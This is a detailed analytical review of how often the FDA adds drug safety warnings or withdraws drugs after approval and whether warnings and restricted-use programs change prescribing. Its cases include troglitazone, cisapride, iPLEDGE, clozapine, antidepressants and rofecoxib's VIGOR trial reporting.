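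Downing and colleagues (2017) also counted safety communications. According to their abstract, as posted on the library blog katheride's *Hot Topics*, they followed all 222 new drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of 11.7 years. They found 61 added boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals. These events affected 71 drugs (32.0%), and an affected drug's first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

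The most recent count is lower. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) used much the same definition and found that the FDA had acted on 130 (23.2%) of 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* puts withdrawals at 1.4%.

The newest drugs in that study had been on sale for only five years, so the fairest comparison covers each drug's first five years after approval. In that time, the FDA acted on 20.7% of drugs approved before its new powers took effect in March 2008 and on 14.4% of those approved later. The decline could be due to chance (rate ratio 0.69, 95% interval 0.47 to 1.02). It could also reflect the growing number of drugs for rare diseases, whose harms are harder to notice because few people take them.

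At the other extreme, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) reported at least one safety action for 36 of 52 cancer drugs. Its count also included additions to the ordinary Warnings and Precautions section.

| Study | Drugs | Events counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasser and colleagues | 548, approved 1975–1999 | New boxed warnings, withdrawals | 10.2% (20% estimated over 25 years) |
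| Downing and colleagues | 222, approved 2001–2010 | The same, plus safety communications | 32.0% |
| Doernberg and colleagues | 560, approved 2001–2019 | The same, plus safety communications | 23.2% |
| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 cancer drugs, approved 2011–2020 | All of these, plus ordinary warnings | 69.2% |

If ordinary warnings were excluded, at most 12 of the 52 cancer drugs (23%) would count. Downing's team found a similar share, 21.4%, for cancer and blood-disease drugs, according to Fricker, a reporter for the medical news site ecancer. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, a study of drugs for rare diseases, also found a much lower share when only the more serious actions were counted. About 69% of the drugs had some safety-related label change, but only 14.5% had a boxed warning added or strengthened or were suspended from sale.

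### What a high rate means

Suppose one regulator approves 100 drugs, 20 of which have an undetected serious harm, and later discovers half of those harms. A second regulator approves 100 drugs, 10 of which have such a harm, and discovers all of them. Both add ten warnings, but the first has weaker approval standards and leaves ten dangerous drugs without a warning.

A low withdrawal rate can therefore be a sign of weak monitoring. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that 63 of the 462 products had been withdrawn in Africa, compared with 309 in Europe. African patients are probably no less prone to drug injuries, but the researchers cite a World Health Organization finding that only 4% of African countries had at least moderately developed pharmacovigilance systems.

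The FDA had required follow-up studies with safety analyses for 13 of the 52 cancer drugs. Of those 13, 12 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active surveillance helps to detect harm. But the FDA may have asked for safety analyses because it was already worried about those drugs, in which case they would have had more safety actions anyway.

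MDedge quoted the view that safety communications show the FDA is doing a good job of following new drugs. That view is reasonable for a rare injury that no affordable trial could have detected, but less reassuring for a harm already visible in the trials. Lasser and colleagues describe two drugs of the second kind. Before the FDA approved them, reports had linked alosetron to bowel damage, and grepafloxacin to a heart rhythm abnormality and two possible deaths. Both drugs later left the market.

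### Which drugs regulators revise most

Accelerated approval lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease on an indirect measure of benefit, such as tumour shrinkage, while the company continues testing it. In Downing's study, these drugs had 2.2 times the rate of later safety events (1.15 to 4.21). *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* cites a study of 382 drugs with a similar result for all the FDA's faster routes. Drugs approved through those routes averaged 0.94 safety-related label changes a year, compared with 0.68 for the rest. The FDA accepts less evidence for these drugs, which leaves more to discover after approval. It also accepts greater toxicity, because the patients are very ill.

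Psychiatric drugs had the largest excess, at 3.78 times the rate (1.77 to 8.06). Fricker reports that 60% of them had at least one event. Part of the excess may come from warnings that apply to a whole class of drugs. In Lasser's data, for example, six blood-pressure drugs known as ACE inhibitors all received a boxed warning about pregnancy at the same time. This one discovery counted as six events, with recorded delays ranging from 1.5 years for the newest drug to 11.7 years for the oldest.

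The evidence on review deadlines is more disputed. Since 1992 companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews, and the agency has aimed to decide most applications by a deadline. By 2008 the deadline was ten months, or six for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) showed that approvals bunch just before the deadline. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth.

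In March 2008, Carpenter and colleagues reported that 14% of drugs approved shortly before the FDA's deadlines later received a boxed warning or left the market, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA replied that the data contained errors. Carpenter admitted omitting "four or five" boxed warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of the 226 others.

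Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs. If four of the 13 had belonged in the other group, the ratio would have fallen from 3 to about 1.6, so a few coding errors could change the result substantially. The 2012 paper adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, and found 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the paper still contained errors and left out obvious confounders, and that with better data the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was one of the FDA officials who had disputed the 2008 study.

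Downing and colleagues provide some independent support for Carpenter's finding. In their study, drugs approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (1.19 to 3.05). The association is probably real, but haste need not be the cause. Reviewers can approve a straightforward application early, while one with worrying data takes until the deadline. Drugs in Downing's study that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate of later events. Among drugs approved since late 2013, Doernberg and colleagues found that those with reviews of over 400 days had safety actions sooner. One would expect the opposite if short reviews were the main problem. But Carpenter's explanation was narrower. He argued that deadlines cut short the last discussions about labels and risk management, which could happen even in a long review.

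### How long each stage takes

The delay between the first injury and safer use of a drug has four stages. Someone has to notice the harm, the regulator has to start evaluating it, the evaluation has to end in a decision, and doctors and patients have to change what they do. Studies rarely measure these stages separately. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators*, a paper on detecting signals in British medical records, reports little information on when harms were added to labels and even less on when anyone first noted the signal.

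Onakpoya and colleagues looked up when each of 462 withdrawn products was launched, when the reaction that led to its withdrawal was first reported in a publication, and when a country first withdrew it. One withdrawal was in 1938, and the rest were between 1953 and 2013.

| Stage | What researchers measured | Median (middle half of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to signal | Launch to first published report, products launched after 1960 | 4 years (1–10) |
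| Signal to evaluation, and evaluation to decision | First report to first withdrawal, same products | 3 years (0–8) |
| Decision to changed practice | Not measured | – |

The longest measured stage is the first, before anyone had published a report. Across all 462 products, the median was eight years for this stage and six for the next. The gap is modest, and neither figure is exact. The first is counted from launch, when hardly anyone has taken the drug, so it overstates how long the harm went unnoticed. The second is counted from the earliest report the researchers could find, which may have been a single unconvincing case.

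Earlier reports did not lead to quicker withdrawals. The paper also describes a trend towards shorter delays for newer drugs, but the study's method produces part of that trend. A drug launched in 2005 could be included only if it was withdrawn within about nine years, while one launched in 1960 could be included even if its withdrawal took fifty.

In some cases, the regulator's part of the delay was much longer than average. The VIGOR trial produced a safety signal for rofecoxib ten months after approval, and the drug stayed on sale for another four and a half years. Regulators often know of a risk for years before giving it a boxed warning. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* reports that 14 of 19 postmarket boxed warnings followed an ordinary warning, by a median of 3.6 years. Some of that time may have gone into collecting the stronger evidence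 that a boxed warning needs. This is harder to argue for beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs whose labels Lasser and colleagues compared. In 1983, timolol received a boxed warning about stopping the drug suddenly. Metoprolol received one in 1985 and atenolol in 1987, while three other beta-blockers still had none.

The FDA's 2007 powers were meant to shorten the step from evaluation to decision. Doernberg and colleagues found no significant overall change in the time to a first safety action. Among drugs with an action in their first five years, however, the median fell from 3.1 years for older drugs to 1.8 for newer ones. Some actions seem to have come sooner, though the study can't show that the law was the reason. By the study's figures, about 7% of the newer drugs had an action within 1.8 years, while only about 5% of the older ones had one within two years. The lower median therefore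 doesn't seem to be due only to the FDA acting less often in the fourth and fifth years.

Regulators may also act years after their counterparts in other countries, or not at all. Of Onakpoya's 462 products, 179 were withdrawn in only one country. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* compared France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom on 185 medicines with EU-wide approval. At least one of the four countries had sent doctors a safety letter or reported a withdrawal for 53 medicines, but all four had done so for only 17. France had acted on 50 and Spain on 21.

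### Troglitazone in Britain and the United States

Troglitazone, a drug for type 2 diabetes, could cause liver failure. Glaxo Wellcome withdrew it in Britain on 1 December 1997, two months after launch. In the United States, it stayed on sale (as Rezulin) until 21 March 2000. Lasser and colleagues count 3.1 years from approval to withdrawal. Onakpoya's method counts only to the first withdrawal in any country, so it would give a delay of less than one year.

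The two regulators had much the same evidence in December 1997. The American package insert had disclosed in March that 20 of 2,510 trial patients stopped treatment because of abnormal liver tests, and that two of them developed reversible jaundice. The Independent's report on the British withdrawal cited 130 cases of liver damage, and six deaths in the United States and Japan. Business Week's *Rezulin* (1997) reported 150 injuries and four deaths. Only about 5,000 people in Britain had taken the drug, so the British decision rested largely on foreign cases that the FDA could also see.

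The FDA kept troglitazone on sale with stronger warnings and regular liver tests, but these did not prevent further deaths. Business Week thought the agency had "made the right call". In March 1999 an FDA expert panel judged that the drug's benefits still outweighed its risks, according to *With demise of Rezulin, FDA suggests alternatives*. Two similar drugs then reached the American market, rosiglitazone in June and pioglitazone in August. The National Federation of the Blind's *Rezulin Withdrawn from Market* reports that when the FDA finally asked the manufacturer to stop selling troglitazone, the agency said both newer drugs offered the same benefits without the same risk to the liver.

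When the FDA and Britain disagreed about troglitazone in 1997, many American patients were already controlling their blood sugar with it and would have had to switch, while almost everyone who might have taken it in Britain had yet to start. The FDA also seems to have had more faith that blood tests would catch liver injury in time. The number of users explains little of the disagreement, because with more users, more people lose a useful drug if it is withdrawn, but more people may also suffer liver damage if it stays. The new drugs explain why the FDA later changed its mind, but neither country had them in 1997.

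By the FDA's own reasoning, the case for withdrawing troglitazone was strong once pioglitazone went on sale, seven months before the agency acted. The agency could reasonably have spent some of that time checking that the newer drugs were less toxic to the liver. Public Citizen, a consumer group, said that 61 people had died because the FDA acted too late.

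## Whether warnings and restricted-use programs work

The FDA kept troglitazone on sale because it expected doctors to follow the new warnings and test their patients' livers. It also relied on doctors to follow rofecoxib's new label, which from April 2002 advised against long-term use of the 50 mg dose. Graham told the Senate Finance Committee that the label change had "absolutely no effect" on how often doctors prescribed high doses.

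### High-dose rofecoxib

Graham gave no prescribing figures to support the claim. A study he worked on counted prescriptions in Tennessee's Medicaid program, but it did so for 1 July 2001, nine months before the label changed. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Vanderbilt research shows high doses of popular pain reliever prescribed* (2004) reports that nearly 10,000 patients over 49 were taking rofecoxib that day, and that more than 1,000 of them had a 30-day supply of 50 mg pills. *Use of rofecoxib at 50 mg for more than 5 days*, a summary of the same study, uses a slightly broader measure and reports that 17% of rofecoxib prescriptions were for more than 25 mg a day. Many of these patients were already at risk, since doctors had treated 15% of them for heart failure and 22% for other heart disease in the previous year.

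The data can't show that doctors ignored the label, though the university's July 2004 announcement of the results could give that impression because it said patients "continue to be prescribed" high doses. Testing Graham's claim would require a matching count from after April 2002, and preferably several from before it, in case high-dose use was already rising or falling. His claim is plausible, given how little some other warnings achieved, but his testimony doesn't establish it.

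The effect of the withdrawal is much easier to see. According to California Healthline's *Number of COX-2 Inhibitor Prescriptions Decreased by 43% in 2004*, American prescriptions for all COX-2 inhibitors fell from 4.5 million in September 2004 to 2.7 million in December.

### Cisapride

Cisapride (Propulsid), a drug for night-time heartburn, could cause fatal heart rhythms in people who had certain illnesses or took certain other medicines. Some of those medicines, such as the antibiotic erythromycin, interfere with how the body breaks down cisapride. In June 1998 the FDA added these illnesses and medicines to the drug's boxed warning as contraindications, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors about them.

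Smalley, Shatin and colleagues (2000), in *Contraindicated use of cisapride*, examined the records of two managed care organisations and a state Medicaid program for the year before and the year after the FDA's warning. The share of cisapride users with a contraindication fell from 26% to 24% at one site, from 30% to 28% at another and from 60% to 58% at the third. The improvement was also minor among patients who started the drug after the warning. Smalley and colleagues concluded that the FDA's action had "no material effect".

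That conclusion is slightly too harsh. The number of cisapride users in the study also fell, from 24,840 to 22,459, and the second year's percentages exclude patients who had stopped taking it. If use fell equally at each site, the number of people taking cisapride despite a contraindication fell by about 13 to 17%. The warning may not have caused all of that decline, and most of the dangerous prescribing continued.

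A second study, described in Public Citizen's newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, suggests why. It examined 131,485 cisapride prescriptions that patients received after contraindications began to appear on the label, and found that 4,414 (3.4%) overlapped with a contraindicated medicine. This rate is far below Smalley's figures, partly because it leaves out patients whose illnesses ruled out the drug. The same doctor had prescribed both medicines in half of the overlapping cases, and the same pharmacy had dispensed both in 89%. Poor communication between doctors therefore explains at most half of the overlaps, while a pharmacy computer system that blocked the combination could have prevented most of them.

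In early 2000 the FDA told doctors to use cisapride only as a last resort and to perform an electrocardiogram first (Gottlieb, 2000, *FDA tells doctors to use heartburn drug as last resort*). The manufacturer stopped general sales within months, by which time the FDA had reports of at least 80 deaths.

### Liver tests on troglitazone

The warnings on troglitazone required doctors to order liver tests. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *More Evidence that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Regulatory Actions Fail* (2001) summarises a study that followed testing through four periods. The label required no tests in the first period, then six in the first year of treatment, later eight, and finally twelve.

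The share of patients who had a liver test before starting the drug rose from 15% to 44.6%. In the last period, a third of patients had a follow-up test after one month, and only 13% of those who stayed on the drug had one after five months. Fewer than 5% had every required test. *Impact of regulatory labeling for troglitazone and rosiglitazone on hepatic enzyme monitoring* (Cluxton, Li and colleagues, 2005) found a similar pattern in Ohio's Medicaid program, where testing before treatment rose from under 9% to about 26%.

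A long series of tests is hard to complete even when everyone is trying. If each of 12 monthly tests has a 90% chance of taking place, independently of the others, only $0.9^{12}$, or 28%, of patients will have all of them. The 5% figure therefore makes doctors look somewhat worse than they were, but the difficulty of completing a long series does not explain the 13% at five months.

The drug may still have become safer to use. *Troglitazone (Rezulin) and hepatic injury* (2001) found that the rate of reported severe liver disease fell each year the drug was sold, from 16.0 per 100,000 person-years to 6.1 and then 3.6. The paper suggests that publicity led doctors to choose and manage their patients more carefully. That could have happened without monthly testing, for example if doctors stopped giving the drug to people with liver disease. However, the rates are based on spontaneous reports,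 and doctors often report less the longer a drug has been on the market. The rate could also have fallen because patients who had already taken troglitazone safely for a year made up a growing share of users. The decline is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't show that the testing rules caused it.

### Which warnings change prescribing

*Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, Higashi and Dorsey, 2012) reviewed 49 studies of FDA warnings about 16 drugs or drug classes. Some warnings had strong and immediate effects, but many had delayed effects or none. These differences followed a pattern that *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes* also describes.

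| What the warning asked for | Usual result |
|---|---|
| More monitoring or laboratory tests | Small, short-lived rise in testing; less use of the drug |
| Not combining two drugs | Fewer combinations, but often only after months or years |
| Not using a drug in one group of patients | Often a large fall in that group, and a smaller fall among patients not at risk |
| Avoiding one named drug | Particularly large fall, with some patients switching to similar drugs |
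| The same caution, repeated | Larger but later effect, mainly on new prescriptions |

Warnings seem to work best when a doctor can comply with one decision, such as choosing another drug. Monitoring, by contrast, requires the doctor, the patient and a laboratory to act every month. Some doctors apparently respond to a monitoring warning by avoiding the drug, which protects patients from its harms but also denies it to people who could have used it safely.

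These results are less certain than the table makes them look, because many of the studies had weak designs. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 patients take a drug one year before a warning, 90 when the warning appears and 80 a year later. A comparison of the years before and after would credit the warning with a fall, even though use was already falling at the same speed. An interrupted time series avoids this mistake by fitting a trend to each period:

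$$y_t=\beta_0+\beta_1t+\beta_2D_t+\beta_3(t-T)D_t+\varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is use of the drug in month $t$, $T$ is the month of the warning, and $D_t$ is 0 before the warning and 1 afterwards. The old trend is $\beta_1$, any sudden change when the warning appears is $\beta_2$, and any change in the trend is $\beta_3$. In the example, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ would be zero. Piening, Haaijer-Ruskamp and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of safety-related regulatory action on clinical practice*, found that studies with adequate time-series designs reported more mixed effects than simple before-and-after comparisons did.

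Even a good time series can't separate the effect of a warning from that of the news coverage that accompanies it. A commentator in Healio (2012) thought this made the findings of Dusetzina and colleagues unreliable. The objection is fair if the question is whether a label's wording changes what doctors do. It matters less to a regulator deciding whether to issue a warning, since publicity is one of the ways a warning reaches patients. But a warning that gets no news coverage may achieve less than earlier studies suggest.

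### How a restricted-use program works

A restricted-use program makes some of the precautions a condition of getting the drug. Isotretinoin, a treatment for severe acne, causes life-threatening birth defects if a patient takes it while pregnant. A program called iPLEDGE has controlled every prescription since the mid-2000s, and it became a REMS in 2010. FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* sets out its rules. For a patient who can get pregnant, it works as follows:

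1. The doctor and the pharmacy obtain certification. The doctor registers the patient in a central database that all manufacturers of isotretinoin share.
2. The doctor explains the risk, and the patient agrees to use contraception. She takes pregnancy tests in a medical setting before treatment.
3. She takes another test each month during treatment and answers questions to confirm that she understands the risk. The doctor enters the test result in the database.
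4. Before dispensing, the pharmacist requests an authorization from the database, which checks the registrations and the safety requirements. Without an authorization, the pharmacist can't supply the drug.
5. The patient has seven days to collect the prescription. If she misses the deadline, she needs a new test.
6. The manufacturers collect reports of pregnancies and send the FDA periodic assessments of the program.

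The fourth step is the main difference from a warning. Patients could still get troglitazone if their doctor forgot the liver test, whereas under iPLEDGE the prescription can't be filled if the pregnancy test is missing. But the program has no way to confirm that patients use contraception, and a pregnancy can begin the day after a negative test.

### Pregnancies under iPLEDGE

Women taking isotretinoin have continued to become pregnant under iPLEDGE, the drug's restricted-use program. In a 2019 study, Tkachenko and colleagues found that pregnancies reported to the FDA peaked at 768 in 2006 and ranged from 218 to 310 a year between 2011 and 2017. The fall is encouraging, but the peak may partly reflect better reporting when iPLEDGE began, and the counts do not account for how many women were taking the drug.

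Shin and colleagues made a better comparison in 2011, using the records of Kaiser Permanente in California. Before iPLEDGE, doctors confirmed a negative pregnancy test by putting a yellow sticker on the prescription. There were 3.11 pregnancies exposed to the drug per 1,000 courses of treatment under that system and 2.67 under iPLEDGE, a fall of 14%. There were only 29 such pregnancies in all, so the confidence interval runs from roughly a 60% fall to an 80% rise. The results are therefore consistent with iPLEDGE being either very successful or useless. Because the study compared iPLEDGE with an earlier program, it also provides little evidence about what would happen with no restrictions.

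Evidence about other programs is no better. In 2013 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services examined drug companies' assessments of 49 REMS. Nearly half lacked information that the FDA had requested, and the FDA had concluded that only seven of the programs met all their goals. The inspector general also found that the FDA had no reliable way to assess whether a REMS worked. *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents*, a study of anaemia drugs in cancer patients, notes that no earlier analysis had measured how use changed after a REMS required patients' consent.

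A REMS is hard to evaluate partly because it usually covers every patient from the day it starts, which leaves no one to compare them with. The FDA could introduce a new program in some states a few months before others, and then compare pregnancies or injuries between them. Some patients would start the program later, but that delay is easier to justify when nobody knows whether the program protects them.

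The burden of iPLEDGE is better documented than its benefit. In December 2021 the manufacturers moved the program to a new computer platform, and the transfer of users' records went wrong. Many patients, doctors and pharmacists could not log in, and the call centre could not handle the calls. Because a pharmacist needs an authorization for every prescription, the failure interrupted treatment even for patients who had met every requirement. A month later, most users had regained access, but the FDA said a significant amount of work remained.

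The FDA has since relaxed some of the rules. Its advisers discussed the program in March 2023, and that November it told the manufacturers to allow home pregnancy tests after treatment began and to end a 19-day wait for patients who missed the first deadline to collect their drug. It approved the detailed changes in February 2026, then moved the start date from 8 August to 15 November so that the manufacturers could test the computer system, though it allowed home testing in the meantime (FDA, 2026). The changes also drop the goal of documenting every pregnancy's outcome. This spares patients and doctors some paperwork but will make the program's effect on birth defects even harder to measure.

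### Clozapine and lost access

Clozapine treats schizophrenia in people whom other medicines have not helped. The Medical Letter says that it is generally considered the most effective antipsychotic for the disease, and that it reduces the risk of suicide more than others do. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a dangerous shortage of infection-fighting white blood cells. Under its REMS, doctors had to report patients' blood counts before a pharmacy could dispense the drug.

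A late or missing result could therefore leave a severely ill patient without the treatment that worked. Patients and carers told the FDA's advisers in November 2024 that the program sometimes made the drug harder to get. The advisers voted 14 to 1 against keeping the program, according to Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025). In February 2025, the FDA stopped expecting people to take part, and it formally ended the program on 13 June.

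FDA (2025) argued that clozapine's label, with its boxed warning and a new guide for patients, is enough because doctors understand the risk of neutropenia much better than they did when the agency approved the drug in 1989. It drew on 20 years of data from several health systems, including data from Sentinel. The agency did not conclude that the drug had become safer. The risk is greatest in the first months of treatment and never reaches zero, so the agency still recommends regular blood tests.

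The troglitazone results give reason to doubt that a label alone will keep doctors testing, but doctors had been testing clozapine patients for decades, so the habit is more likely to last. The balance of harms also differs. Missing one blood test is unlikely to let a dangerous fall in white blood cells go unnoticed, especially after the first few months, while missing the drug may bring psychosis back. The FDA did not estimate how many patients had gone without clozapine, so it judged that the program did more harm than good without measuring both sides.

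### The antidepressant warning

A warning can also keep people from treatment. Varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, received a boxed warning about psychiatric effects in 2009. The FDA removed it in 2016, after a trial of about 8,000 smokers found no significant increase in those effects. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration Drug Safety Communications* reported that varenicline use in Medicaid fell by 38% after the FDA's warnings. Some people who did not take it probably kept smoking, at much greater risk to their health.

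The dispute over antidepressants is harder to settle because the harm described in the warning is probably real. In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 trials in about 4,600 children and teenagers. Suicidal thoughts or behaviour occurred in about 4% of those on an antidepressant and 2% of those on placebo, a relative risk of 1.95 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). Nobody in the trials died by suicide. That October the agency announced a boxed warning for children and teenagers, and in 2007 it extended the warning to adults up to age 24.

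In 2014, Lu and colleagues used an interrupted time series to study about 7.5 million people in 11 health plans before and after the antidepressant warnings. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% lower among teenagers and 24% lower among young adults than the earlier trend predicted. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, used as a proxy for suicide attempts, were 22% higher among teenagers and 34% higher among young adults. Suicide deaths did not change.

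Barber and colleagues replied that the proxy was poor. By Lu's own account, it captured only 38% of attempts. It also included accidental overdoses and poisonings with stimulants and tranquillisers, so growing misuse of those drugs could have raised it. Barber and colleagues pointed to national data on hospital visits and surveys of teenagers that showed no matching rise in attempts. This is a strong objection to the estimates of 22% and 34%, but a much weaker one to the finding that prescribing fell, which came directly from pharmacy records.

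Soumerai and colleagues reviewed the evidence again in 2024 and chose 11 studies with stronger designs. These studies found fewer visits for depression, fewer diagnoses and less treatment after the warnings. Monitoring for suicidal thoughts, which the warnings were meant to encourage, had not increased. The researchers also linked the warnings to more poisonings and suicide deaths, and urged the FDA to reconsider the warnings. The link to deaths is the least certain finding, because many other factors affect suicide rates and every American doctor received the warning at about the same time.

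The trials and the population studies can both be right. Patients on placebo still saw doctors regularly during the trials, while a teenager whose doctor avoids prescribing antidepressants may get no care at all. A drug could therefore cause suicidal thoughts in a few patients, and a warning about that risk could still harm more people by leaving depression untreated.

In October 2026, Dawson and Pies concluded in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* that studies of individual patients point to a protective effect in adults and no increase in suicide deaths among younger people. They accept that some concerns about children are legitimate. They also correct the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who had told Congress that the boxed warning covers homicidal behaviour. Their conclusion about deaths doesn't contradict the FDA's trials, which measured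 suicidal thoughts and behaviour and were too small to measure an effect on suicide deaths.

In the same month, the MHRA (2026), Britain's medicines regulator, announced more prominent warnings for antidepressants. Leaflets will carry a boxed warning directing patients to information about suicidal thoughts, and the regulator expects manufacturers to put a warning card in or on each pack. *Pharmacies could stock antidepressant suicidal behaviour warnings* (Marshall, 2026) reports that pharmacies may hand out the cards until the new packs arrive. The regulator says it does not want to discourage use, and it plans a further leaflet for 2027 covering benefits as well as risks. That leaflet may reduce the chance that the warnings frighten patients away from treatment, but the American experience is a good reason to track diagnoses, prescriptions and self-harm from the start.

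### Alosetron's return

Alosetron (Lotronex), a treatment for irritable bowel syndrome, left the American market in November 2000, nine months after its approval, because it could cut off blood flow to the bowel or cause severe constipation. It returned in 2002 for women with severe symptoms that other treatments had not relieved. Doctors had to enrol in a prescribing program, and patients had to sign an agreement explaining the risks.

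Graham considered the drug's return a failure of regulation. He told senators that managers in the FDA's Office of New Drugs had controlled what the agency's advisers heard, and that one manager had removed material from a safety reviewer's presentation the day before the meeting. If this is accurate, the advisers may not have considered every possible restriction. Bringing the drug back may still have been right, since some patients had disabling symptoms and no good alternative.

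In 2010 Chang and colleagues estimated that there was about one case of reduced blood flow to the bowel per 1,000 patient-years under the program, a rate low enough for a well-informed patient with severe symptoms to accept. However, the estimate depends on doctors reporting their cases, and it can't show how many injuries the restrictions prevented among women who took the drug. The clearest benefit of the restrictions was to keep the drug away from people with milder symptoms, who had less to gain.

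### Speed, burden and reversibility

| | Warning on the label | Restricted-use program | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate if the company acts alone; about 90 days under an FDA order | Usually 120 days for a proposal, then time to build the system | A week for rofecoxib; much longer if the company fights it |
| Reversal | Seven years for varenicline's boxed warning | Seven months from the advisers' vote for clozapine; over three years to revise iPLEDGE | About a year and a half for alosetron; rofecoxib never returned |
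| Burden | Little paperwork, but some patients lose a useful drug | Registration, tests and interrupted treatment | Every user must stop or switch |
| Measured effect | From 2 percentage points (cisapride) to a 31% fall in use (antidepressants in teenagers) | Uncertain 14% fall in exposed pregnancies (isotretinoin) | Use of the drug ends; the effect on health depends on what replaces it |

The effects in the last row are not directly comparable, because a fall in prescribing can be a success or a failure, depending on whether patients should avoid the drug or need it. Withdrawal can also move patients to drugs with their own risks. After rofecoxib left the market, prescriptions for older NSAIDs, which are harder on the stomach, rose by about 40% in one large group of insured patients.

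Limiting pill strength or pack size is also a simpler way to restrict use. Marie Griffin, who led the Tennessee study, suggested in 2004 that Merck should either stop making the 50 mg rofecoxib pill or sell it only in packs of five, enough for a few days of acute pain. Doctors could still have prescribed the dose for months by ordering several packs at a time, but they could not have done so out of habit, and patients would not have needed to join a registry.

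## Conflicts of interest at the company, the regulator and the journals

Merck sold about $2.5 billion of rofecoxib in 2003. The FDA office responsible for acting against the drug had also approved it, and the journal that published the VIGOR trial sold reprints of the article to Merck. All three therefore had reasons to interpret uncertain evidence in the drug's favour. Most evidence of their behaviour comes from e-mails and memos that Merck had to hand over in lawsuits. These documents are good evidence of what people knew on a given date, but weaker evidence of motive, because lawyers chose them to win cases.

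### Three heart attacks missing from the VIGOR article

The VIGOR article of November 2000 reported 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, but the true total on rofecoxib was 20. In December 2005, Curfman and colleagues, editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published an expression of concern about the article after a Merck memo dated 5 July 2000 emerged in litigation. According to the editors, at least two of the article's authors knew about the three additional heart attacks by the date of the memo, two weeks before they submitted their first revision and four and a half months before publication.

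The editors recalculated the results, including those for patients who already had a medical reason to take aspirin for their hearts.

| Patients | Heart attacks, rofecoxib against naproxen, as published | Relative risk (95% interval) | With the three added | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 against 4 | 4.25 (1.39–17.37) | 20 against 4 | 5.00 (1.68–20.13) |
| Reason to take aspirin | 8 against 0 | Infinite | 8 against 0 | Infinite |
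| No such reason | 9 against 4 | 2.25 (0.63–10.02) | 12 against 4 | 3.00 (0.91–12.78) |

The omission barely changed the overall result. It mattered more in the last row, because the article had concluded that the two groups of patients differed in risk. A doctor could have taken this to mean that rofecoxib was safe for anyone who didn't need aspirin. All three missing heart attacks were in patients who didn't need it, and the editors called the article's conclusion misleading.

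According to CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, Merck replied that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date set in advance. Thomas Schnitzer, an author from outside the company, gave a fuller defence in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). He said the trial's safety board had chosen the date, and that researchers must not change such rules during a trial. He added that a fourfold and a fivefold risk are essentially the same.

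He was right about the overall risk, but the cut-off date is a weaker defence. Fixing a date in advance stops researchers from choosing the one that makes their drug look best, but they can still report later events separately and label them as late. The trial also kept counting stomach events, where rofecoxib did well, after it had stopped counting heart attacks. Schnitzer put the gap at about two weeks. The editors' estimates suggest at least a month, since they add about 380 patient-years of rofecoxib treatment, and 4,047 patients can contribute at most 337 in a month.

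Schnitzer also said the authors outside Merck did not learn of the three heart attacks until six months after publication, which would mean that academic scientists put their names to a safety study without seeing all the data on safety.

The editors also alleged, based on a computer diskette, that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before its first submission in May 2000. Schnitzer said the deleted table was empty. If so, nobody removed any numbers, but the authors had still planned a table of cardiovascular events and then dropped it.

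### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Merck's best evidence that rofecoxib did not harm the heart came from its Alzheimer's trials, in which more patients died on rofecoxib than on placebo. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) used court documents to compare Merck's internal death counts with what it told the FDA and what it published.

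| Deaths, rofecoxib against placebo | Study 091 (692 patients) | Study 078 (1,457 patients) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck's internal analysis, April 2001 | 13 against 3 | 21 against 9 | 34 against 12 |
| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 | 14 against 8 | 15 against 9 | 29 against 17 |
| Kronmal's analysis of the complete data | – | – | 57 against 29 |

In the internal analysis, a Merck statistician followed all patients, including those who had stopped taking their pills, and found a death rate three times as high on rofecoxib (hazard ratio 2.99, 1.55 to 5.77). The figures Merck sent to the FDA three months later gave a ratio of about 1.7, and a simple test on those totals gives a P value of about 0.07.

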